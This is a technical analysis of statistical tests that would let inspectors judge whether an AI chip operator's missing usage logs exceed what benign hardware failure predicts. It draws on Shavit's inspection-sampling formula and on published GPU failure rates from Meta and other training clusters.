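# Testing whether missing AI chip usage logs exceed what hardware failure predicts

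## What a usage log is, how it goes missing, and what a statistical test can decide

A usage log is a tamper-evident record of what an AI chip did, which an inspector can check later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "tamper-evident" to mean that someone can still interfere with the device, but an inspector will notice quickly and cheaply.

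Researchers have proposed usage logs to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. Two states might agree, for instance, to train no model above a certain size without safety tests, and each would want proof that the other complies. The operator is the party that owns or runs the chips and must account for their use, and the inspector is the party that checks the logs, whether a regulator, another state or an international body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists on-chip logging as one of six possible layers of verification, alongside network taps, power sensors and human sources such as whistleblowers. One purpose of these layers is to make operators account for all use of known AI data centers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to do this by requiring the recorded workloads to add up to the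 data center's total capacity. A gap in the records could hide a forbidden training run.

Chips and storage devices fail, so even an honest operator will be missing some logs. A benign loss is the loss of a log through hardware, software or power failure, with no intent to conceal. An operator with something to hide can destroy logs and blame such failures. The inspector therefore has to judge whether more logs are missing than failure alone would explain.

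No verification scheme of this kind is known to be in use. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that logging on individual chips is one to five years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes on-chip metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI training chip, already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari notes that these were designed for debugging rather than to resist tampering.

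### What a log records and where it sits

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed design. A chip used for training holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip, copies those weights, and computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that no other data will match in practice. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The inspector later uses the hash to demand the original weights and an account of the training run that produced them.

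Other designs record less. O'Gara and colleagues describe meters that count clock cycles or another measure of activity, with a cryptographic signature to prove which chip the count came from. Such a log shows how much work a chip did but little about what the work was.

Shavit's design uses three storage places, and they differ in who controls them:

- **The chip.** The hash goes into non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which only the firmware can write to. This suits a data center with no outside network connection.
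- **The host server.** The full copy of the weights, too large for the chip's own store, goes to long-term storage that the operator controls.
- **The inspector's server.** Instead of keeping the hash, the chip can sign it and send it to a central server that the inspector trusts. The chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

A missing log is one that should exist for a registered chip and period but that the operator cannot produce or the inspector cannot read. In Shavit's worked figures, a chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a working chip has about a 5% chance of taking no snapshots in a 30-day month, so an empty month does not by itself prove that a log was lost. Numbering snapshots consecutively would reveal a gap between two of them, and regular entries for idle time would distinguish an idle chip from one that is not logging.

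### Benign ways to lose a log

A log stored on a chip can be lost when the chip dies or when the operator returns the chip to its maker with the log still inside. Such returns were routine at Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff pulled graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that now does most AI training) out of service after serious memory errors, tested them in a separate cluster, and returned those with repeated errors to the vendor.

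The same study contains the nearest real case of on-chip log loss. Titan's GPUs recorded memory errors in a small permanent store, and their count was lower than that in the machine's separate console log. Tiwari and colleagues suspected that an error sometimes shut down the node before the GPU had written the entry, and the vendor confirmed this. They gave no figure for the shortfall. The mechanism should still worry designers of usage logs, because the write failed just when there was an error to record.

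The permanent store can also fail on its own. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* describes a fault in which the store fails a health check and the driver treats its contents as unreliable. Faulty software can corrupt a record too. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* shows an error counter reading of more than 18 quintillion, which a driver update corrects.

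The obvious danger on the host server is a failed drive. In Shavit's design, this would usually destroy a snapshot's weights but not its hash, which is stored elsewhere. The inspector would still know that the snapshot took place but could not obtain the weights.

Logs sent to a remote server can be lost before they arrive. In September 2024 Microsoft lost security logs that its cloud customers use to spot intruders. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* traces the loss to an internal monitoring agent, some copies of which stopped uploading properly after a fix for one bug triggered another. The fault began on 2 September. Business Insider reported that, according to Microsoft's notice to customers, it lasted until 19 September. Cybersecurity Dive describes a partial loss of more than two weeks of data, which Microsoft ended by rolling back a change to the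 service. Shavit's rule on acknowledgement would guard against this sort of loss, but a broken connection would then stop the chip.

These causes differ in how much they leave for an inspector to examine.

| Benign cause | What else an inspector could examine |
|---|---|
| Dead chip | The chip itself, with its serial number; error and reboot records on the host |
| Chip returned to its maker | Shipping and warranty papers; the maker's own records; the chip registry |
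| Failed drive | The drive; the matching hash, if it sits elsewhere |
| Firmware or driver bug | The same fault on other chips that run the same version |
| Broken transmission | Network records; a common start and end to the gap on many chips |
| Shutdown before the chip writes its entry | Host records only |
| Corrupted store on a working chip | The fault warning; otherwise very little |

Large computing centers already keep many of these secondary records. *OLCF Summit Supercomputer GPU Snapshots During Double-Bit Errors and Normal Operations*, a dataset on the 27,648 GPUs of another Oak Ridge machine, combines GPU firmware error records, reboot logs, job-scheduler records and sensor readings taken every second. A real chip failure should appear in several of these at once. But an operator willing to destroy a usage log may also be willing to forge a reboot record, so records held by the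 chip's maker, or readings from a power meter the inspector trusts, are stronger evidence than files on the operator's machines.

### Why a chip failure rate is only a stand-in

Plenty of published data shows how often chips fail, but we found no published rate of usage-log loss, which is unsurprising because no scheme is known to be operating. Chip failure rates have to be used instead, and they are a poor substitute because they can overstate or understate log loss.

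Many chip failures would not destroy any logs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the resilience of two generations of NVIDIA chips, counts a GPU as failed when it has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the host has lost contact with it. A reset or reboot can bring the GPU back, and the fault does not imply that its permanent memory has been erased. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* likewise prescribe a reset for some memory errors and contacting the hardware vendor for others. Even when a chip burns out, no log is lost if the inspector's server already holds the hash.

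Logs can also disappear while the chip runs normally. Huawei Cloud advises customers with a corrupted store to do nothing if their services still work. During Microsoft's September fault, only the collection of logs failed and services stayed up, so a count of hardware failures would not have included that fault.

If the inspector overestimates benign log losses, the operator gains room to hide something, but if the estimate is too low, honest operators will face accusations. The inspector should therefore label any log-loss figure based on chip failures as an assumption.

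### The logic of the test

Shavit would have the inspecting side investigate if an operator loses "a large number of chips", but does not say how many that is. A statistical test provides a threshold. It begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, which here is that all the missing logs are benign losses and that they occur at an assumed rate. The baseline is the number or rate of missing logs expected under that assumption. Rates are usually given in losses per chip-year, where a chip-year is one chip observed for one year.

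Suppose, for illustration, that benign causes destroy four logs per hundred chip-years. An inspector checks 100 chips, each of which owes one log covering the same three months. That is 25 chip-years, so the baseline is one expected missing log, and each chip has a 1% chance of losing its log.

If the losses are independent, so that one lost log makes another neither more nor less likely, the binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count. For *n* chips, each with probability *q* of losing its log, the probability of exactly *k* missing logs is

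P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

The fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which *k* chips lose their logs. The rest of the formula is the probability that those chips lose their logs and the others do not.

When *n* is large and *q* small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer and needs only the expected number of losses, λ = n × q:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

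For the 100 chips, λ is 1.

| Missing logs | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Suppose the inspector finds four logs missing. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, the probability of four or more missing logs is 1.8%. This is not the probability that the operator is innocent, which also depends on how common concealment is among operators and how many logs a guilty operator tends to hide.

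The inspector turns the p-value into a decision by fixing a threshold in advance. An alarm at four or more missing logs has a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, which is the probability that an honest operator's benign losses set it off. An alarm at three or more catches smaller deceptions but raises the false-alarm rate to 7.9%. No threshold gives a rate between these two, because the number of missing logs is always a whole number.

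Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the operator has concealed logs, and it depends heavily on how many logs are concealed. If the test raises an alarm at four missing logs, an operator who hides three will set it off if at least one of the other 97 chips loses its log innocently, which gives a power of about 62%. An operator who hides a single log sets off the alarm only about 8% of the time, so the absence of an alarm doesn't rule out a small concealment.

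### What an alarm cannot show

The null hypothesis assumes that the baseline loss rate is correct, that every chip shares it, that losses are independent, and that nobody hid anything. A very small p-value is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it does not show which.

The assumption that logs go missing independently is probably the weakest of these. A common cause, such as a power fault or a firmware bug, can erase many logs at once, as Microsoft's faulty agents did. If one bad update erased 20 of the 100 logs in the example, the binomial calculation would give a p-value below one in 10^19. An inspector would be wrong to take that as proof of cheating, even though the arithmetic was correct.

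No test of this kind can establish intent, however good the baseline. Losses above the baseline may come from a deliberate purge, from an operator who bought cheap drives and made no backups, or from a previously unknown fault. To tell these apart, the inspector needs other evidence. Power readings might show that a supposedly dead chip was running, and Shavit's physical inspections could reveal signs of tampering with the logging hardware. An agreement could also make intent matter less. Baker and colleagues point out that its drafters could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, and the drafters could presumably do the same for losing too many logs, whatever the reason.

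## Shavit's inspection proposal: how many logs must vanish to hide a training run

An operator who hides a training run by losing logs must lose enough of them to defeat the inspector's checks. The number depends on how the inspector checks, and Shavit gives a formula for calculating it.

Shavit's scheme starts with a directory of who owns each AI chip. A consortium of governments would monitor the factories that make the chips, follow each chip through packaging and sale, and record its serial number and final owner. Operators would periodically report the hashes their chips had saved, with a hashed record of the training run behind each one. The inspector would then pick chips at random from the directory and physically examine them.

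The inspector examines the chip physically because an operator with unlimited access to it can probably defeat its security features, but most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. The inspector confirms the serial number, compares the hashes on the chip with those the operator reported, and looks for signs of tampering. A random sample of chips is enough because a large training run uses many chips, and a single incriminating snapshot reveals the run.

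### The sampling formula

To catch a run with probability *p*, the inspector must examine at least *s* chips in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The values below are for a run to train what Shavit calls Chinchilla-280B, a projected language model with 280 billion parameters. He measures the run's size in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations of training.

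| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| a | FLOPs one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an NVIDIA H100) |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period | 30 days |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

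Dividing H by *a* gives about 115,000 H100-days, where an H100-day is one H100 running at full speed for a day. A 30-day run therefore needs about 3,830 chips. In a fleet of 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of being one of them.

A chip used in the run is only useful to the inspector if it took a snapshot. The probability that it took at least one is 1 − e^(−f × T_m), or 95% here, so about 3,640 chips (3.6% of the fleet) hold an incriminating snapshot. The probability that *s* randomly chosen chips include none of these is (1 − 0.036)^s, which falls below 10% at 63 chips.

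The final factor, T_m / T, accounts for runs that last several monitoring periods. The inspector then has several chances to find the same chips, so each sample can be smaller. Shavit's figure for this fleet is 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. The annual figure matches a run spread over a whole year.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only snapshots taken after the run has passed the size limit H. An earlier snapshot doesn't show that the run exceeded H, because the operator could have stopped before then. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, and the 115,000 H100-days in the example are the second half of such a run. An inspector who wants to catch a run at H can put a smaller value into the formula, but will then need a larger sample.

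He also assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed. Real training is less efficient, so a real run would need more chips or more time, which would usually leave more logs to hide.

Two other assumptions favor the inspector. The first is that the inspector can reliably trace a snapshot to the training run that produced it. Shavit leaves how to do this securely and efficiently to future research. The second is that the inspector can monitor every chip. In practice, some chips would be exempt because they run climate models or other work outside the rules, and the guarantee would not cover them.

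### How many logs the operator must lose

Suppose the operator wants to cut the chance of detection from 90% to 10%. With a sample of 63, no more than about 167 of the 100,000 chips can still hold an incriminating snapshot, so the other 3,475 incriminating logs have to vanish. Cutting the chance to 50% would still require losing about 2,550 logs.

Owning more chips doesn't help the operator, because the inspector enlarges the sample to match. As long as the run uses a small part of the fleet, cutting the chance of detection from 90% to 10% always requires losing about 95% of the incriminating logs.

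The inspector can compare 3,475 with the number of logs that would go missing anyway. If the benign loss rate were, for illustration, 1% per chip-year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 82 logs in 30 days. If losses were also independent, an alarm set at 105 missing logs would have a false-alarm rate just under 1%. Hiding this run would bring the total to more than 3,500 missing logs.

An error in the assumed rate could not plausibly explain a gap of that size, because chips under an honest operator would have to be losing logs at 43% per chip-year. The operator would instead have to attribute the losses to an extraordinary event, such as a fire or a disastrous firmware update.

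For smaller runs, the number of missing logs is itself open to argument. The table below applies the same calculation to two earlier language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, using the training sizes Shavit lists. The last two columns give the loss rate per chip-year that would account for all the missing logs without any concealment.

| Run, completed in 30 days | Chips needed | Logs that must vanish | Rate that would explain them, fleet of 100,000 | Rate that would explain them, fleet of 10 million |
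|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-280B | 3,830 | 3,475 | 43% | 1.42% |
| PaLM | 990 | 895 | 12% | 1.11% |
| GPT-3 | 120 | 110 | 2.3% | 1.01% |

In the fleet of 100,000, hiding a run the size of GPT-3 would raise the number of missing logs to about 192, well above the alarm level of 105. But an operator could reply that the true rate of benign log loss is 2.3% rather than 1%, and an inspector with no data on log loss would struggle to refute this.

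In a fleet of 10 million chips, benign causes alone would destroy about 8,200 logs a month, and that total would typically vary by about 90 by chance. Hiding a run the size of GPT-3 would remove only 110 more. Even if the inspector knew the benign rate exactly, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect that loss only about 13% of the time. The 3,475 logs removed to hide Chinchilla-280B would stand out clearly against a known rate, but a true annual rate of 1.42% would produce the same total without any hidden run.

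Shavit estimated that ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, so no single operator would have owned that many. The figure still matters because he suggests that an international inspector might treat all operators as one, to guard against several of them each contributing a few chips to a shared run. But this also pools the operators' benign losses, which makes it easier to hide a run among them.

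### Spreading the run over a longer time

An operator might try to evade random sampling by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%, because the inspector samples the fleet more times during a longer run. Using more chips for a shorter time is worse for the operator, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips, so the inspector is more likely to find a snapshot.

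Shavit's calculation assumes that the logs survive. If an operator can blame missing logs on hardware failure, a longer run looks more attractive because it needs fewer chips. Spread over a year, the Chinchilla-280B run needs only 314 chips, and the operator would have to make about 300 of them unavailable to the inspector. At the assumed loss rate of 1% a year, the fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 logs a year to benign causes. If the 300 all disappeared in the first month, they would stand out against the 82 benign losses expected. The operator could instead report about 25 extra chips as dead each month for a year and only then start the run. The total losses for that year would be consistent with a true loss rate of 1.3%.

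### A missing log in the sample

An operator cannot get a clean inspection by losing the logs. The inspector asks for particular chips by serial number, and any chip that the operator cannot produce, or that has no readable log, counts as a finding.

In the 30-day example, about 3,560 of the 100,000 chips would have missing logs, counting both concealed and benign losses. An inspector who sampled 63 chips would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one with missing logs. If the operator had not destroyed any logs, the inspector would instead have had a 90% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot.

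| Missing logs in a sample of 63 | Honest operator | Operator hiding the run |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5% | 90% |
| At least two | 0.1% | 66% |

A single gap is weak evidence, since one honest operator in twenty would have one, but two gaps would justify a closer look at the whole fleet. The test only works if dead chips stay in the pool the inspector samples from. If the operator could remove a chip from the directory just by reporting that it had failed, the sample would never include it.

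Some working chips happen to take no snapshot in a month, which complicates the count. A fleet of 100,000 would have about 4,980 of them, 60 times the assumed number of benign losses, and a sample of 63 would include about three. If the operator could erase hashes and pass the affected chips off as ones that had taken no snapshots, the expected number in the sample would rise only from about three to five, which the inspector could easily miss. The numbered snapshots and idle-time entries mentioned earlier would make this deception much harder.

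### Accounting for chips that have died

Shavit says little about failed chips. He wants the directory updated when chips are resold or damaged. In a footnote, he proposes an investigation for the "rare scenario" in which one operator loses many chips or has them "destroyed beyond recognition", but he gives no test for when to start one. The footnote does not mention the more ordinary case of a chip that is still in the building, with a legible serial number and an unreadable log.

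Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, fills part of this gap by describing how to control the disposal of old chips. An operator could claim to have melted down chips that it had really moved to a secret site. To prevent this, inspectors could watch the destruction, using surveillance equipment when they are absent, or an agreement could require operators to store old chips until they are obsolete. If either rule applied to failed chips, an operator could not excuse missing evidence by saying the chips had already been scrapped. A storage rule would also keep the chips available for examination, but it would conflict with the practice of returning faulty chips to their maker.

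Baker also offers a simpler sampling formula, which leaves out the chance that a chip took no snapshot. It gives 59 chips instead of 63 for the example above. Neither his plan for chip accounts nor his estimate of inspection costs allows for chip failures.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. They point out that an operator could combine a small violation of each kind into a large one, and they suggest lowering the thresholds to leave a margin. The same reasoning applies to missing logs, because chips falsely reported as dead could work alongside chips at a secret site. An inspector therefore could not safely tolerate missing logs right up to the number needed to hide a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues do not say how many failed chips would be acceptable, but they do list graded responses to ambiguous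 findings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* combines a chip registry and random physical checks with compute accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips were doing for most of the time, then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The descriptions of the registry and compute accounting include no allowance for failed chips, but the method implies that the unverified chip-hours on supposedly dead chips must total less than a forbidden run would need.

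At the assumed 1% loss rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips easily meets this limit. If the inspector treats all 82 chips with missing logs as unverified for the full 30 days, that leaves about 2,500 chip-days unverified, or 2% of the 115,000 needed for Chinchilla-280B. In a fleet of 10 million, the same loss rate leaves about 247,000 chip-days unverified, more than twice what the run needs. Honest operators could then pass only by proving that most of their dead chips were idle, for example by removing them from the server racks in view of the inspector's cameras.

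## Meta's training clusters: binomial and Poisson tests against a failure rate

The calculations so far have assumed that benign causes destroy one log per hundred chip-years. Meta's detailed published fault counts from two large training runs show how hard it is to replace that assumption with a measured rate.

### Two runs, two rates

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The chips work in step, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) uses that count as a benchmark for another cluster.

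The largest row in Meta's table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the error, because the table's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only 94.9%. Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions has the same flaw, since the six GPU rows add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%.

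Converting this to a rate takes two steps:

16,384 chips × 54 days / 365 = 2,424 chip-years

268 GPU faults / 2,424 chip-years = 0.111, or 11.1% per chip-year

If the percentage were right and the count wrong, the rate would be 10.1%. It would be somewhat higher than either figure if Meta used fewer than 16,384 chips for part of the run.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and they classify 678 interruptions by cause. Of these, 251 fall into the categories that Meta counted as GPU faults in the Llama 3 run. The Llama 3 servers held eight GPUs each, and if the later ones did too, the conversion is:

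2.3 / (1,000 × 8) × 365 = 0.105 interruptions per chip-year from all causes

0.105 × 251 / 678 = 0.039, or 3.9% per chip-year from GPU faults

| GPU fault | Llama 3 count | Llama 3 rate per chip-year | Later count | Later rate per chip-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (compute) | 148 | 6.1% | 50 | 0.8% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 3.0% | 155 | 2.4% |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.1% |
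| GPU system processor | 17 | 0.7% | no such row | – |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 0.2% | 37 | 0.6% |
| Thermal parts and sensors | 6 | 0.2% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 268 | 11.1% | 251 | 3.9% |

The later total excludes 122 faults in devices on the PCIe link, which connects GPUs and drives to the host. Some were GPUs, and others were drives that a firmware bug had locked in read-only mode. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the rate to 5.8%.

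The baseline therefore fell by a factor of nearly three between the two runs, or about two on the least favorable count. Fewer compute faults accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation lowers the interruption rate by removing suspect chips from the job, but it doesn't make chips last longer. It could increase the number of chips an operator reports as out of service.

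Salpekar and colleagues also give a much higher failure rate in the same paper: one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 29% per chip-year from all causes. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, a cluster that size would have one failure every 50 minutes. The two figures would agree if each server held about three GPUs, but that would not fit the job's record of losing only 3–5% of its training time. That loss allows less than three minutes per interruption with three GPUs per server, compared with five to eight minutes with eight. The 100,000-GPU figure may describe a less settled cluster. In any case, Meta's published figures support baselines that differ by almost a factor of three, before accounting for the share of faults that destroyed a log.

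### From interruptions to dead chips

Most of these interruptions probably did not involve a permanently lost chip. A fault can stop a job but leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two estimates of how often this happens. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and a study of 256 GPUs reports that restarting the training processes can resolve 73%. A single defective machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 numerical faults to seven servers.

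Lablup's cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips had 17 failures in 55 days, ten of which produced an error code from the GPU driver. By NVIDIA's classification, two of the ten needed only a software restart, six needed a GPU reset and two needed a server reboot. Replacing the chip is not the standard remedy for any of these codes, although a chip that keeps producing them may eventually be replaced.

*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on 918 NVIDIA GPUs that were running trained models for users. In 4,443 of these, the software restarted on the same GPUs with no sign of a serious hardware problem. The other 1,319 were ambiguous. The study recorded only three episodes that required a GPU reset.

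Counts of actual replacements are rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on 128 second-hand NVIDIA V100s over a year. Of 58 incidents, eight required a replacement part: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's annual failure rate of 6.25% is all eight replacements divided by the number of GPUs. The replacement rate for GPUs alone is one in 128, or 0.8%.

The next table shows these fleets' failure rates on the same scale. The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count (a 95% confidence interval), assuming independent failures.

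| Fleet | Event counted | Events | Chip-years | Rate per chip-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GPU fault that stopped the job | 268 | 2,424 | 11.1% | 9.8–12.5% |
| Lablup | Failure with a GPU error code | 10 | 76 | 13% | 6–24% |
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | Episode requiring a GPU reset | 3 | 317 | 0.9% | 0.2–2.8% |
| *DumpsterCluster* | GPU replaced | 1 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.02–4.4% |

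The last two rows are compatible with the assumed 1% loss rate, but also with rates several times higher or lower. These fleets also differ in chip model, age and workload, so averaging them would not give a reliable baseline.

Other published figures measure different things. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 2–5% of servers had a hardware failure each month. If each server held eight chips and each failure involved one of them, that would be 3–7.5% per chip-year, but a server can also fail because of a drive or a cable. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports a trace of 2,880 GPUs over 160 days in which 3.83% of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any given time, and at least 7.22% during the worst 1% of the trace. These percentages are for servers down at the same time, most of which presumably return to service. An inspector arriving unannounced at that site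 should expect to find about 14 of its 360 servers out of action, and occasionally 26 or more.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 188 GPU memory errors and 76 unavailable GPUs among about 55,000 incidents in three months. An inspector would need to know how many chips were running to turn these counts into a rate.

Even an exact replacement rate would only be a proxy for the rate of log loss. No one can tell whether it is too high or too low until an operator runs a logging scheme and counts the missing logs.

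### The test at a loss rate of 1%

Suppose an operator has 16,384 chips, as many as in the Llama 3 run, and must give the inspector one log per chip, all covering the same 90 days. The null hypothesis is again that all the missing logs are independent, benign losses, which here occur at an assumed rate of 1% per chip-year.

The probability that a given chip loses its log is

q = 0.01 × 90 / 365 = 0.002466

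and the expected number of missing logs is

λ = 16,384 × 0.002466 = 40.4

The inspector needs the probability of *c* or more missing logs, which is one minus the probability of every smaller count:

P(c or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c − 1)]

Each P(k) comes from the binomial or the Poisson formula given earlier, with *n* = 16,384 and the values of *q* and λ above.

| Missing logs | Binomial | Poisson |
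|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 61 or more | 0.148% | 0.150% |
| 62 or more | 0.094% | 0.095% |
| 75 or more | 0.00007% | 0.00007% |

The lowest alarm threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1% is 62 missing logs, whether the inspector uses the binomial or the Poisson formula. The binomial variance is 1 − *q* times the Poisson variance, which makes it only 0.25% smaller here, so the inspector can use either.

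This test would flag an operator who hid 30 logs about 92% of the time, but one who hid 10 only 4.5% of the time.

Suppose 75 logs are missing. At a loss rate of 1%, an honest operator would lose at least that many in about one quarter out of 1.4 million, so the count would be overwhelming evidence against the null hypothesis. At 2%, the count would be slightly below the expected 80.8, and about three honest operators in four would lose 75 or more.

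Even a true rate of 1.3%, rather than 2%, would excuse the operator. The alarm for the same false-alarm limit would then be at 77, so 75 missing logs would not trigger it. If the inspector kept the alarm at 62 when the true rate was 2%, honest operators would set it off about 99% of the time. The error in the rate therefore matters far more than the choice between the binomial and the Poisson.

### When the baseline is an estimate

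In practice, the inspector would estimate the loss rate from a reference fleet, a group of chips whose losses the inspector has reason to believe are benign. The calculation above ignores the random error in that estimate.

An exact test can compare the two fleets without assuming any rate. Suppose that the site under inspection has *x* missing logs in *t* chip-years and that the reference fleet has *y* in *u* chip-years. If both have the same true loss rate, each of the *N* = *x* + *y* missing logs had the same chance of occurring at the site, namely the site's share of the chip-years:

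π = t / (t + u)

The number at the site then follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and probability π. The p-value is the probability of *x* or more:

p-value = Σ [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × π^k × (1 − π)^(N − k), summed from k = x to k = N

Statisticians call this a conditional test because it takes the total *N* as given. The unknown loss rate has dropped out of the formula.

The 16,384 chips contribute 4,040 chip-years in 90 days. Suppose the reference fleet lost ten logs in 1,000 chip-years, again a rate of 1% per year. If the site has 75 missing logs, the total *N* is 85, and the site's share of the chip-years, π, is 0.80. If the site and the fleet lose logs at the same rate, about 68 of the 85 should be at the site, and the probability of 75 or more is 3.6%. The same count seemed almost impossible when the inspector knew the rate exactly, but it is only mildly suspicious when the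 rate is estimated from the reference fleet.

The same formula gives a new alarm level, which is the smallest number of losses at the site that has a p-value of 0.1% or less, given the number of losses in the reference fleet. The count just below it is an upper prediction limit, the most that an honest site should lose after allowing for chance in both fleets.

| Evidence for the 1% rate | Alarm level | p-value of 75 missing logs |
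|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 62 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 100 losses in 10,000 chip-years | 68 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 losses in 1,000 chip-years | 105 | 1 in 28 |

With 100 reference losses, the test is nearly as sensitive as it would be with a known failure rate. With ten, the operator could have 43 more missing logs without failing the test. If the only reference were the single GPU replaced in *DumpsterCluster*, the site could lose 295 logs without failing, although the expected number at that fleet's rate would be only 32.

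A reference fleet must be large to be useful. At a loss rate of 1% a year, an inspector would have to watch 10,000 chips for a year, or 40,000 for three months, to observe about 100 losses. Few inspectors could do this without data from several operators.

More data reduces random error but does not correct for a difference between the two fleets' true failure rates, as Meta's two runs show. If the later job had 4,000 servers, its 678 interruptions represent about 74 days of work and 6,460 chip-years. The earlier Llama 3 run would then account for 27% of the combined chip-years, and with equal rates it should have had about 142 of the two runs' 519 GPU faults. It had 268, far too many for chance to explain. If these faults had been missing logs, an inspector using the later run as the reference would have concluded that something was badly wrong with the earlier one, even though the difference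 came largely from how Meta managed its chips. The reference fleet should therefore match the site in chip model, firmware, maintenance practice and age, since failure rates change as chips get older.

### Who supplies the failure rate

An operator who plans to hide logs benefits from a high declared failure rate. If the true rate at the 16,384-chip site is 1% but the operator persuades the inspector to accept 2%, the alarm threshold rises from 62 missing logs to 111. The operator could then hide 50 logs with a 0.15% chance of triggering the alarm. Fifty chips running for 90 days provide 4,500 chip-days, which by Shavit's figures is more than enough for a training run the size of GPT-3.

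Such an operator could choose from plenty of high published rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware depreciates at 0.3 a year, based on how long GPUs lasted in the Titan supercomputer. At that rate, about 1,200 missing logs in 90 days would be normal for this site. At the Llama 3 rate of 11.1%, about 450 would be. If an operator was held to the 11.1% rate but achieved the 3.9% of Meta's later run, it could conceal about 290 losses.

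Operators also influence the failure rate by deciding what counts as a failure. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. A monitoring system takes a suspect machine offline, and after testing, software or written rules determine which part is faulty. Many faults may disappear once a technician removes a component and plugs it back in, and poorly maintained rules lead to unnecessary replacements. Wan and colleagues describe ByteDance's policy of removing whole groups of suspect machines from a job without first finding the exact fault, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle costs more. Lablup likewise warns that operators exclude servers for slow performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed defects. These practices are sensible, but they let an operator raise its apparent failure rate without falsifying any record, by removing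 chips on weaker evidence of a fault.

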